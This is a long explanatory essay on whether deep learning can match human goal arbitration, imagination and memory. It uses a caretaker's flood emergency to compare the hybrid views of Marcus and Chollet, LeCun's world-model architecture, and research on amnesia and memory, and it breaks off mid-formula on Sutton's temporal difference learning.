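# Can deep learning match human flexibility with conflicting goals, imagination and memory?

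## The three human abilities and how current AI systems work

Deep learning is a method of building software by training it instead of writing out its rules. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units, and adjust the numbers inside it (its weights) to reduce its errors or increase the reward it earns. The best-known products are language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but deep learning is also used in programs that play Go, recognise speech or steer robots. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it can handle unfamiliar situations the way people do. Some think neural networks need explicit symbols or program search added to them (the hybrid view). Others think neural networks can suffice, but not in the form of today's language models (the new-architecture view). A third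 group thinks today's models will suffice once they have more training, tools and memory (the extension view).

Much of the dispute concerns three human abilities: resolving conflicts between goals, imagining an action's results (often by comparison with a similar case), and remembering lessons from experience. A person can need all three in an ordinary emergency.

A caretaker is in her first week at an old block of flats when a tenant rings at night to say water is coming through a second-floor ceiling. She could close the main valve in the basement, but a man on the fourth floor is in the middle of home dialysis, which needs running water. While the leak is only a drip, his treatment comes first. Once the water nears the cupboard with the electrical switchgear, the danger to everyone else may outweigh his need to continue, and she might ring him, ask him to end the session safely, and then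 shut off the supply.

She has also found two smaller, unlabeled valves. Before touching either, she tries to picture what would happen. At the school where she used to work, the heating pipes formed a loop, and closing one valve did almost nothing because water still came from the other side. The pipes here are older and carry drinking water, but if they also form a loop, she will have to close both valves. When another pipe bursts a month later, she goes straight to the right pair, and she still remembers how to run the boiler.

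### What an observer could check

For comparing people with machines it helps to define each ability by behaviour, without any claim about what goes on inside.

Goal arbitration is deciding how far to serve each of several conflicting goals, and revising the balance as circumstances change. An observer can test it by changing one fact and seeing whether the choice changes as it should. If the dialysis patient turns out to be in hospital that night, the caretaker should close the main valve at once, but a change in the colour of the front door should not affect her decision. A caretaker who always protects the patient, however bad the leak is, is following a fixed rule rather than weighing the goals.

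Imagination here means predicting how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. A world model is whatever produces those predictions, in a person or a program. The evidence for a world model is that predictions made before acting are right more often than luck or habit would explain. The strongest evidence comes from correct predictions about actions that nobody has tried in that place. These predictions often come from analogy, which applies the relations in a known case to a new case with different surface features. The school's heating is a fair test because only the relation between the valves and the loop applies to the flood, while the hot water and radiators are irrelevant.

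Durable memory becomes evident after a delay, when the original experience is no longer available. Its demanding form is continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier ones. Testers therefore have to check what was learned earlier as well as what is new.

All of this matters most in novel situations, meaning those that can't be solved by recalling or lightly adapting cases met in training. Being new in some detail isn't enough, because no two floods are identical. Novelty also depends on past experience, so the flood is novel to the caretaker but routine to the plumber who fitted the pipes. A language model's training text may include thousands of plumbing forums, so an outsider can rarely be sure whether the model is more like the caretaker or the plumber.

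The psychologist James McClelland, who worked on neural network models of the mind in the 1980s, regards success with new and unsolved problems as the hallmark of intelligence. In his essay *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, from around 2021, he says one reason such problems are hard is that there is no limit on the considerations that may turn out to be relevant. He illustrates this with a story he believes he heard from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A bridge player is about to play an easy-looking hand when he notices that a spectator, who has seen everyone's cards, is not walking away. He infers a hidden difficulty, works out the one thing that could go wrong, and adopts a plan that would ordinarily fail but succeeds here. The theory of bridge includes nothing about watching spectators. McClelland's account of the limits of AI systems is now out of date, but a hard test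 would still have to include problems with open-ended considerations like this one.

### Scoring machines against a sample of adults

The most developed proposal for measuring these abilities, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or general AI, a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, although definitions differ.) Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on these eight.

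Goal arbitration falls mostly under what Burnell and colleagues call executive functions. These include conflict resolution, the ability to handle conflicting information, contradictory goals or competing responses and select an appropriate action. They also include cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. Planning is another executive function, while analogy belongs to reasoning. Imagination is not a separate category, but parts of it appear under planning, thought generation and causal problem solving.

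This scheme usefully separates the faculties of learning and memory. Learning is acquiring knowledge or skill through experience, study or instruction, and memory is keeping and retrieving it over time. If the caretaker reads that the valves work as a pair but keeps treating them singly, even though she recalls everything she knew before, she has failed to learn. If she understands the point but has forgotten it by the following month, her memory has failed.

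Testers score an AI system by giving it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Ideally, the tasks are private, so they could not have leaked into its training data, and an independent third party audits both the tasks and the results. Testers also give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, and the ten percentages make up its cognitive profile. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

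So far this is a plan for measurement. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests, with learning among the worst covered. If a score for executive functions averages many tasks, a system could also do well overall while handling contradictory goals badly. And psychologists have often studied conflict with small laboratory exercises, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, which are very different from weighing one tenant's treatment against a building's wiring.

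### How memory and imagination are linked in people

The caretaker pictured the valves by drawing on memories of a school, and psychologists have a theory of why imagination might typically work this way. In *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory*, Schacter and Addis (2007) treat episodic memory, the memory of particular events, as something the brain rebuilds at each recall. Their constructive episodic simulation hypothesis is that this rebuilding serves to help people imagine the future. Because the future never repeats the past exactly, imagining it requires recombining details from old experiences, which would be harder if memory stored events as fixed recordings. This flexibility also means that details sometimes end up in the wrong event, so Schacter and Addis regard some memory errors as by-products of a useful process.

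If the hypothesis is right, people who lose their episodic memory should have trouble imagining. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. They compared five men who had amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, with ten healthy men matched for age, education and IQ. Each man heard ten short cues and described the scene he imagined in as much detail as he could. Seven cues were everyday settings such as a beach, a pub or a market, and three were possible events in his own future. The researchers told the men not to recount real memories and kept a card with the cue on the desk so that nobody lost track of the task.

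On a scale of overall richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the controls 45.1 (P = 0.002). The gap was widest on an index of spatial coherence, where the patients averaged 0.10 and the controls 3.68 (P = 0.007). Unlike the controls, the patients tended to describe separate images rather than a place. They did not report finding the task harder than the controls did. Giving one patient photographs, sounds and smells did not improve his scenes, which suggests that he had trouble assembling the parts rather than finding them.

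The study had only five patients, and the main scorer knew which participants were patients, although a second scorer who did not know checked two participants' descriptions and largely agreed. One patient, P01, was densely amnesic but imagined scenes as well as his controls did. In a later review, *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) report that P01 showed activity in what remained of his right hippocampus while he constructed scenes, and that the deficit appeared again in seven new patients. They also mention a study that found no deficit, but say its patients had only mild memory problems. Brain scans of healthy people also suggest a link between memory and imagination, because remembering an event and constructing a new scene activate much the same network of regions.

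How memory and imagination are linked is less settled. Schacter and Addis hypothesize that memory supplies the material for imagination. Mullally and Maguire contrast this with scene construction theory, in which the hippocampus builds the coherent spatial scenes that both remembering and imagining depend on. Scene construction theory fits the patient who could not use the parts he was given, and it also accounts for such patients' trouble finding their way around.

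Amnesia does not remove every kind of imagination. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave amnesic patients two tasks about what might have been that did not depend on personal memories. The patients did about as well as matched controls. They could take a sequence of events apart, add elements and reach plausible alternatives. Working out what follows from closing a valve seems at least as close to this spared ability as to picturing a beach. The human evidence therefore supports a strong link between memory for events and imagining scenes, and a weaker one between memory and reasoning about consequences.

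### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network has to predict each token from those before it. For every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the error is

loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

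Suppose the text reads "water is coming through the ceiling" and the network, given "water is coming through the", assigns "ceiling" a probability of 0.25. The loss is about 1.39. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. If the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments store grammar, facts and a good deal of practical knowledge in the weights, because all of this knowledge helps with predicting the next token.

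The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second network trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning has also taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

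Then the developer normally freezes the weights and releases the model. Every user gets the same weights, and nothing a user types changes them. One reason for freezing them is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. After release, the model can respond to new information only through its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. It can still improve at a task from examples or experience within that window, which researchers call in-context learning. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training or in context, whereas robust adaptation would require them to keep gaining and retaining knowledge over time.

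The model usually runs inside a harness, software that provides tools and notes, runs the model in a loop and manages its context. The harness sends the model text, carries out any action the reply requests, such as a search or a command, adds the result to the context and sends everything back. It may also save notes to a file and put them into the context weeks later. This external memory changes what the whole system can do without changing the model's weights. An AI system on the night desk of the block of flats could work out during the first flood that the valves form a pair, but it would have that information in the second flood only if the harness had saved and retrieved it.

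Any test result therefore depends on what the testers count as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the model together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this has an awkward consequence, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the score reflects how well it searches, not what it remembers.

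### Three questions that need different evidence

People debating whether deep learning can match human flexibility often conflate what any neural network could do, what today's models do, and what general AI would require.

Mathematics gives some reason to think a neural network could have these abilities, since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and supporters of the hybrid view expect training to have trouble finding them with a practical amount of data. One network that clearly succeeded in novel situations would show that deep learning can produce these abilities, but one model's failure would not rule out other designs.

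Testing can determine whether today's models have the three abilities, but each result applies only to the model and harness tested, on that date. A poor score in 2026 is compatible with all three views. Someone who holds the extension view can expect further training to close the gap, while someone who argues for a new architecture can take the same score as a sign that it will not.

Whether general AI needs these abilities in human form is harder to test. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes rather than how, and they think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some tasks most people can do, but say researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to real-world performance. By that standard, the night desk needs to have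 the information about the valves next month, whether it is stored in weights or in a file. A file may be enough for a fact about valves, but it is less clear that one would be enough for a skill, such as judging how bad a leak is from the sound of a pipe, which the caretaker learns over years and could not easily write down.

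## The view that neural networks need symbols or search added

The hybrid view is that general AI needs both deep learning and symbolic AI, which is built from explicit rules. Its supporters think training does not give neural networks variables, which ordinary computer programs have always had. A variable is a placeholder that can stand for any item. The rule "if x is greater than y, print x" works for numbers the programmer never thought of, because it refers to x and y rather than to particular numbers. Symbolic AI works poorly on photographs and speech, where nobody can write down all the rules, but deep learning does well there.

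The best-known supporter of this view is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he argues that networks generalise by interpolation, answering a new case by blending the answers to similar training cases. He thinks they are bad at extrapolation, or going beyond the range of those cases.

### A rule applied to a number the network has never seen

Marcus's simplest evidence is an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, so that f(12) = 12. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit for each digit. He trained the networks only on even numbers, then tested them on odd numbers too.

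| Number | In binary | Program that returns x | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (even, used in training) | 1100 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 (even, new) | 1110 | 14 | 14 |
| 15 (odd, new) | 1111 | 15 | 14 |

A program with a variable copies x, and it makes no difference whether x is odd. The network's mistake follows from the way training changes weights:

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit).

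Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was 0 in every training example, and the weights leading out of it never changed. The correct last digit of the output was also always 0, so training pushed the last output unit towards 0 whatever the other digits were. Given 15, the network copied the first three digits and put a 0 at the end. Marcus found that adding units or layers did not help.

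The rules "copy the first three digits and write 0" and "copy all the digits" fit every training example equally well. The plain network in the experiment learned the first rule, though people tend to prefer the second, which is more general. Engineers can prevent this failure without adding symbols. If a network uses the same weights at every digit position, what it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Image networks similarly use the same weights all over a picture, so they can recognise a circle in a corner where they have never seen one. Marcus accepts that this works for objects that move around an image, but says deep learning has no general solution.

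The weakness he describes would matter most in novel situations. A system with the caretaker's rule, that stopping a leak on any loop requires closing two valves, only has to find out whether the pipes in the flats form a loop. A system that interpolates would rely on similar buildings in its training data. If most old buildings with drinking-water pipes had a single supply, it would close only one valve and the leak would continue.

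### Causal models and reusable parts

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) describe the gap differently, as one between recognising patterns and building models of what causes what. Someone with a causal model of the pipes can explain why the first valve did nothing, imagine what would have happened if the pipes had not formed a loop, and plan what to do next. Lake and colleagues think children start with some simple models of this kind. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they understand that other people have goals. A child watching an expert play a new video game can therefore assume the character is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and work out which objects are good or bad.

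They also emphasise compositionality, the ability to build new ideas from known parts. Someone who understands "valve", "loop" and "upstairs" can understand a valve on an upstairs loop without having seen one. Marcus cites an experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. The networks did well when the test items closely resembled the training items, but failed badly when they had to recombine familiar parts systematically.

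Lake and colleagues are less committed to explicit symbols than Marcus. They expect that future networks might have these abilities built in or learn them, and they want fast pattern recognition to speed up slower reasoning with causal models. If a network learned good causal models through training alone, that would be evidence against Marcus's view but not theirs.

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, thinks the problem lies in the design of the whole system. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he calls language models "closed-scope" systems. Their scope is far wider than one person's, because it covers a large share of the tasks that have examples on the internet, but he thinks they cannot generalise to very different contexts. People can, which is why the internet now documents many tasks that nobody knew how to do a century ago. He attributes many of the models' weaknesses to gaps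 in their cognitive architecture, the basic plan of a thinking system. He thinks gradual improvement could not fill those gaps with any realistic amount of computing power, though a language model could still be a significant part of a general AI. Goertzel was writing about GPT-4 and its contemporaries and expected their individual failures to date quickly, so his argument depends on whether later models show the same pattern of failures.

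### Using a network to guide a search for programs

François Chollet wrote the neural network library Keras and designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained network as a static database. Training fits a very complicated curve to the data and then freezes it. A prompt works like an address in this database. If a user asks how to sort a list and wants the answer in pirate talk, the model retrieves some knowledge about sorting and a memorised way of changing the style. Chollet objects that a network on its own cannot assemble what it has stored into a new program while it is being used.

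Sorting also illustrates his point about exact rules. Training a network to sort five numbers takes a massive amount of data, and the network will still make occasional mistakes. It has to be trained again to sort ten numbers, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

Chollet's remedy is program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that turns each example input into the correct output. This can work with just a couple of examples, but the number of possible programs grows extremely fast with program length. A programming language with 50 basic operations would allow 50¹⁰ ten-step programs, or nearly 100 million billion. If a trained network could narrow each step to three likely operations, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, would remain. Chollet sees this as one of the roles for deep learning, with the network suggesting where to look so that the search can find a program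 that works exactly.

Many existing hybrids depend on rules that people wrote by hand. Engineers wrote the procedure that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, uses to search through possible moves, and only the networks that guide the search learned from data. Chollet wants future systems to generate the symbolic part themselves and save useful pieces in a shared library, so that systems can reuse them instead of solving the same problem again.

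Language models without extra reasoning scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, even after growing roughly 50,000-fold. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, using a great deal of computing power on each puzzle. Chollet accepts that this surprising result showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence. He attributes it to test-time adaptation (searching or learning during the test itself) and sees it as support for his view that systems have to recombine what they know on the spot. But his definition of test-time adaptation includes searching through reasoning steps written in ordinary language. Supporters of the extension view can also claim the result, because o3 is a language model with more training and more time to reason.

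### Rule-like behaviour without built-in rules

In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) defends a modest version of associationism, the theory that learning consists of gradually strengthening or weakening associations in response to experience. He argues that deep learning has largely defeated critics' long-standing objection that this kind of learning is too weak to produce structured thought.

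Rothschild points out that very different systems learn in much the same way. A language model predicts missing words, an image generator predicts the noise added to a picture, and a game-playing network predicts how promising a position is. In each case, training makes many small corrections to reduce errors, and nobody builds logical inference into it. Yet some of these systems behave as if they were reasoning. He concludes that a system trained by associative learning need not itself work by association.

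Language models can also get around some of the difficulties Chollet describes by writing out their working. Chollet says that when they cannot run code, they add large numbers with only about 70% accuracy because they guess from similar sums. But a model that writes out its working can add 4357 and 8936 one column at a time. It can add 7 and 6, write 3 and carry 1, then move to the next column, until it reaches 13,293. Each step is a small sum it has seen many times, and it can read the carried digit from the text it has already written.

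Rothschild surveys existing systems and runs no new experiments, and he is mainly interested in what AI suggests about human learning. He grants that researchers still disagree about how well networks handle compositionality, and that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them. He also emphasises that success has depended on carefully designed architectures, including image networks that process every small area in the same way. This partly supports Marcus, since engineers had to build in some structure, but that structure is a pattern of connections rather than a set of explicit rules.

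A trained network might also develop something that works like a variable. Marcus would then be right that flexible thinking needs variables, but wrong that engineers have to add them.

### Are harnesses symbolic AI?

Marcus now argues that the industry has quietly adopted his approach. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he discusses leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. He describes a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points inside a deterministic loop. He considers this classical symbolic AI and credits it, rather than scaling, with making Claude Code better. In an interview for the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he says the same of harnesses in general, including their loops, conditionals and Python interpreters.

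He has a point about the interpreters. When a model sorts a list by writing and running a Python program, the program provides the variables and the exact procedure, so the network does not have to do the sorting itself. Some systems are clearly hybrids, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model with a symbolic deduction engine.

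But Claude Code's use of if-then rules does not show that they are responsible for its success. Testing that would require comparing different models in the same harness and the same model in different harnesses, which Marcus does not do. His definition of a hybrid is also too broad. Every neural network in use has ordinary code around it, including the Atari-playing networks he criticised in 2018, which needed a loop to pass them each new screen and carry out their moves. If loops and conditionals are enough to make a system a hybrid, those networks were hybrids too, and he was wrong to criticise them as pure deep learning.

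Supporters of the hybrid view disagree about which systems count as hybrids. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For Goertzel, a chatbot that calls the symbolic calculator Wolfram Alpha is still a language-model system, as long as the language model does most of the coordinating. Belle and Marcus also say hybrids are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

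The harness claim therefore protects the hybrid view only by making it hard to distinguish from the extension view, whose supporters already expect models to use tools. Finding out where the symbolic part comes from would be more informative. If engineers had to write new rules for every unfamiliar kind of problem, that would support Marcus. If a model given only a general-purpose interpreter could write a suitable program for a problem unlike those in its training, the network would be doing much of the abstract work that he says networks cannot do. That result would fit Chollet's idea of guided program search better than Marcus's view, although supporters of the extension view would expect it too.

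Other critics of language models reject the hybrid approach. R&D World reported that Marcus, in an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, pointed out that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had come to share his doubts about language models. But Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". It also reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers symbolic methods incompatible with the way neural networks learn.

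### Which predictions of failure have held up

Several specific predictions have not held up. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a definition in words. In his example, a person told once that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether a friend has one. Today's language models can do the same with a word the user has just invented. Marcus also thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you could make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but chatbots now answer these routinely.

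Chollet wrote that a language model is helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.5% on his own test, ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026), which is hard to reconcile with that claim. He also argued that companies fix embarrassing failures one at a time, with more than 25,000 people working full time to review mistakes and supply better answers. This could explain why chatbots stopped saying that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, but it explains less well how a model succeeds on a whole set of puzzles chosen to be unfamiliar.

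Other criticisms still apply. Language models learn from far more text than any person encounters, as Rothschild acknowledges. Belle and Marcus point out that a network produces probabilities, so it may break a rule it should always follow. If the night desk at the flats must never cut off the water without first warning the dialysis patient, an instruction in the model's prompt is not enough to guarantee the warning, but a check in ordinary code can always block the command until the warning has been given.

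Marcus's central claim, that networks break down outside the range of their training, is harder to judge. He repeated it in the World Science Festival interview. In 1997 he knew every number his networks had been trained on, but nobody outside the companies that build today's models knows their training data as well. Much of the evidence that Belle and Marcus cite comes from studies published between 2022 and 2025, which tested models that companies have since replaced.

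In the same interview, the physicist Brian Greene said he had tried ChatGPT on a problem about universes with extra dimensions, which he and his colleagues had solved in a paper they had not yet released. With some guidance, ChatGPT got most of the way to their answer in about half an hour. Marcus replied that such reports are mixed and that Greene's involvement was fundamentally important. ChatGPT could not have copied the answer from the unreleased paper, but Greene already knew the answer when he guided it, so this does not show how far it would have got alone.

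## The view that neural networks need a new architecture

Yann LeCun agrees with Marcus that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he blames the design of those models, not neural networks in general. Supporters of this new-architecture view want to keep deep learning and change what the networks predict, how they choose actions and when they learn. LeCun accepts that language models are getting very good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. But in July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still considered them a dead end.

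In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argues that making language models bigger will not be enough, for two reasons. The first is that they predict tokens. A model can give a probability to every word in a dictionary, but nobody can list every possible next second of video, and he thinks much of common sense comes from dealing with the physical world and never gets written down. The second is that they cannot explore different interpretations of a situation or search for the best course of action, which makes giving them a new goal on the fly "essentially impossible".

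The second reason has become less convincing. People now give a language model a new goal in a single sentence, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. The first reason is still disputed, and most of LeCun's design follows from it.

### One decision, followed through six modules

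LeCun proposes a system of six modules, most of which would learn from data.

| Module | What it does | Ability it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task and chooses subgoals | Goal arbitration |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | All three |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts the results of possible actions | Imagination, including analogy |
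| Cost | Scores a state with a single number, where lower is better | Goal arbitration |
| Actor | Generates plans and improves them | Imagination |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Memory |

Suppose a system like this ran the night desk at the block of flats, with cameras and remote-controlled valves. If water came through the ceiling, the configurator would prepare the other modules for a leak, so that the perception module would detect the water and the switchgear and ignore the colour of the front door. VentureBeat gives the example of finding something to drive in a nail. The configurator would set the perception module to look for heavy, solid objects, and the cost module to check whether an object was close enough and easy to handle.

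Perception then estimates the state of the building, and the actor generates a first plan, such as shutting the main valve at once. The world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module scores each one and adds up the scores, using a formula of this form:

cost of a state = u₁ × IC₁ + u₂ × IC₂ + … + v₁ × TC₁ + v₂ × TC₂ + …

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, such as harm to people or damage to the system. Engineers define these costs, which never change. The TC terms come from the critic, a part that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the multipliers u and v, which determine how much each term counts.

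The table below uses invented scores for three plans. In each sum, the first number is harm to the dialysis patient and the second is danger from the electricity.

| Plan | Leak is a drip | Water is near the switchgear |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the water on | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 20 = 20 |
| Shut the main valve at once | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Ring the patient, let him finish safely, then shut it | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

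The actor looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. If a small change to a plan produces a small, calculable change in cost, the actor can use the same calculus that trains neural networks to work out how to adjust the plan. A valve that is either open or closed doesn't allow small changes, so LeCun would have the actor search through the options instead, as Go programs do. The system then carries out only the first step of the best plan, ringing the patient, and stores the states and costs in memory. It looks at the building again and repeats the process, so the next plan can be different if the patient doesn't answer.

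The best choice changed as the water spread, although the multipliers stayed the same. If the patient were in hospital, his term would be zero and the best choice would be to shut the valve at once. So in theory the design passes the test for goal arbitration.

But it passes because the costs already included the patient's safety and put it on the same scale as an electrical fire. A new situation may involve a consideration that nobody put into the costs, and the configurator would then have to set a suitable subgoal. This is the hardest part of goal arbitration, and LeCun specifies the configurator less than any other module. He calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. He is also wary of letting it adjust the intrinsic costs freely, because some of them would be safety guardrails.

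### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

The world model is the most detailed part of the proposal. LeCun bases it on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next. A program that predicted video by generating every pixel of the next frame would waste most of its computation on things like ripples on a pond, which are unpredictable and usually irrelevant.

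In training, a JEPA receives two inputs, such as a clip of a leaking ceiling (x) and the clip that follows it (y). Networks called encoders turn each clip into a list of numbers that summarises it, sₓ for the first clip and s_y for the second. Another network, the predictor, estimates s_y from sₓ. Training lowers the error

E = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z)),

where D measures how far apart two summaries are, and z stands for whatever the first clip leaves open.

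The error would be zero if the encoders gave every clip the same summary, but the summaries would be useless. Training therefore also has to make each summary as informative as possible about its own clip. One method, VICReg, requires each number in the summary to vary from clip to clip and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. Training must also limit how much information z can hold, because otherwise the predictor could ignore the first clip and copy the answer from z.

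With the unlabeled valves, z could be 0 if the pipes have a single supply and 1 if they form a loop. The model would predict that closing one valve stops the leak when z is 0 and does almost nothing when z is 1. The actor could then choose the plan with the lowest average cost, or one, such as closing both valves, that also avoids large risks. This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but the computation it requires grows quickly. Two possibilities at each of 20 steps produce more than a million futures, so the system would have to discard most of them without examining them.

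LeCun would stack JEPAs so that higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. It is easy to predict that the cook will mix the batter, pour it and flip the crêpe, but the exact path of the cook's hands can be predicted only a moment ahead. In planning, a high-level step such as mixing the batter becomes a condition that the level below must meet.

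LeCun also hypothesises that people and animals have a single world-model engine, which the brain sets up differently for each task. If so, knowledge from one setting would be available in another, and a model set up for the school's heating could be used for the drinking water in the flats. He suggests that analogy may work this way. He doesn't explain how the configurator would pick out the school's heating from everything else the system had learned about.

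A JEPA's predictions contain no pictures, so they seem more like the reasoning about consequences that amnesic patients kept than like the scene-building that many of them lost.

### Where lasting memories would go

The short-term memory can record a change from a single observation. If someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the system updates its entries for the bottle and the two rooms and leaves the other entries unchanged. It could record a closed valve in the same way.

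The system would store longer-lasting lessons in its weights. The world model could adjust when an observation differs from its prediction, and the critic would train on stored states and costs. LeCun also wants the system to turn slow planning into quick habits. After finding a good plan, it would train a separate network to produce the same actions directly. The caretaker does something similar when she goes straight to the right pair of valves a month later.

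Changing weights during use brings back the danger of catastrophic forgetting, and LeCun doesn't explain how his system would avoid it. He has since put more emphasis on memory. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he lists "consistent memory" among the things AI systems need, along with world models and planning. (He also objects to the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised.)

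### Systems A, B and M

LeCun later wrote a proposal, mainly about memory and learning, with the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) starts by contrasting a released AI model, which they say learns essentially nothing, with a toddler who has a new toy. The toddler may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or daydream about what the toy could do, and she switches between these without anyone telling her to.

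They call learning by observation System A. Examples include infants learning the sounds of their native language and language models learning to predict text. System A works well with huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to observe next and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. Someone who only watched videos of burst pipes would often see closed valves and wet floors together, because people close valves when there is a leak. That person might not be able to tell whether closing valves prevents floods or causes them.

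Closing a valve and seeing what happens would help settle the question. This is System B, learning by action, which is how infants learn to walk. It can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually needs very many attempts. Each system could make up for the other's weakness. System A can give System B a world model for simulating actions before trying them, and System B can collect the observations System A most needs.

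Today's language models use both kinds of learning, first predicting text and then training by reinforcement. But engineers choose the data, set the order of the training and decide when it ends. Dupoux and colleagues want to automate that work with System M, a controller that monitors signals such as surprise, uncertainty and, in a robot, low energy. It would respond by opening and closing connections between System A, System B and a store of past experiences. If the night desk's prediction about a valve was wrong, System M might direct the cameras to the pipes, save the episode and start an update to the world model.

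System M could also disconnect the sensors and feed in stored experiences. System B would try different actions, System A would predict the results, and both would learn from the attempts that succeeded. The night desk could practise for a flood this way without operating any valves. Dupoux and colleagues call this learning from imagination and compare it to the way resting rats replay routes they have recently taken. This process would link memory and imagination much as Schacter and Addis suggest they are linked in people.

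LeCun's configurator sets the system up to do a task, whereas System M decides how the system should learn. The 2026 proposal would also build System M through a process modelled on evolution. System M would stay fixed during each agent's life, and the process would improve it over many lives by keeping the designs whose agents did best. But each life counts as only one data point, so the process would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own. The simulations would also have to be realistic and run faster than real time. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and say fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is probably decades away. They say less about conflicts between goals, apart from the choice between exploring and using what the system already knows.

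### Sutton, Sutskever and Hassabis

Richard Sutton also thinks AI systems should learn from their own experience, but he gives reward a much larger role. According to Dupoux and colleagues, he and David Silver argued in 2025 that a system that never interacts with an environment cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge. For example, a model can learn from text what plumbers believe about a valve, but it would have to turn the valve to discover that they are wrong.

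Sutton's best-known method, temporal difference learning, allows a system to learn before it knows how things will turn out. It keeps an estimate V of how well it will do from each state, and after every step it makes a correction:

new V(state) = V(state) + learning rate × [reward + γ × V(next state) − V(state)],

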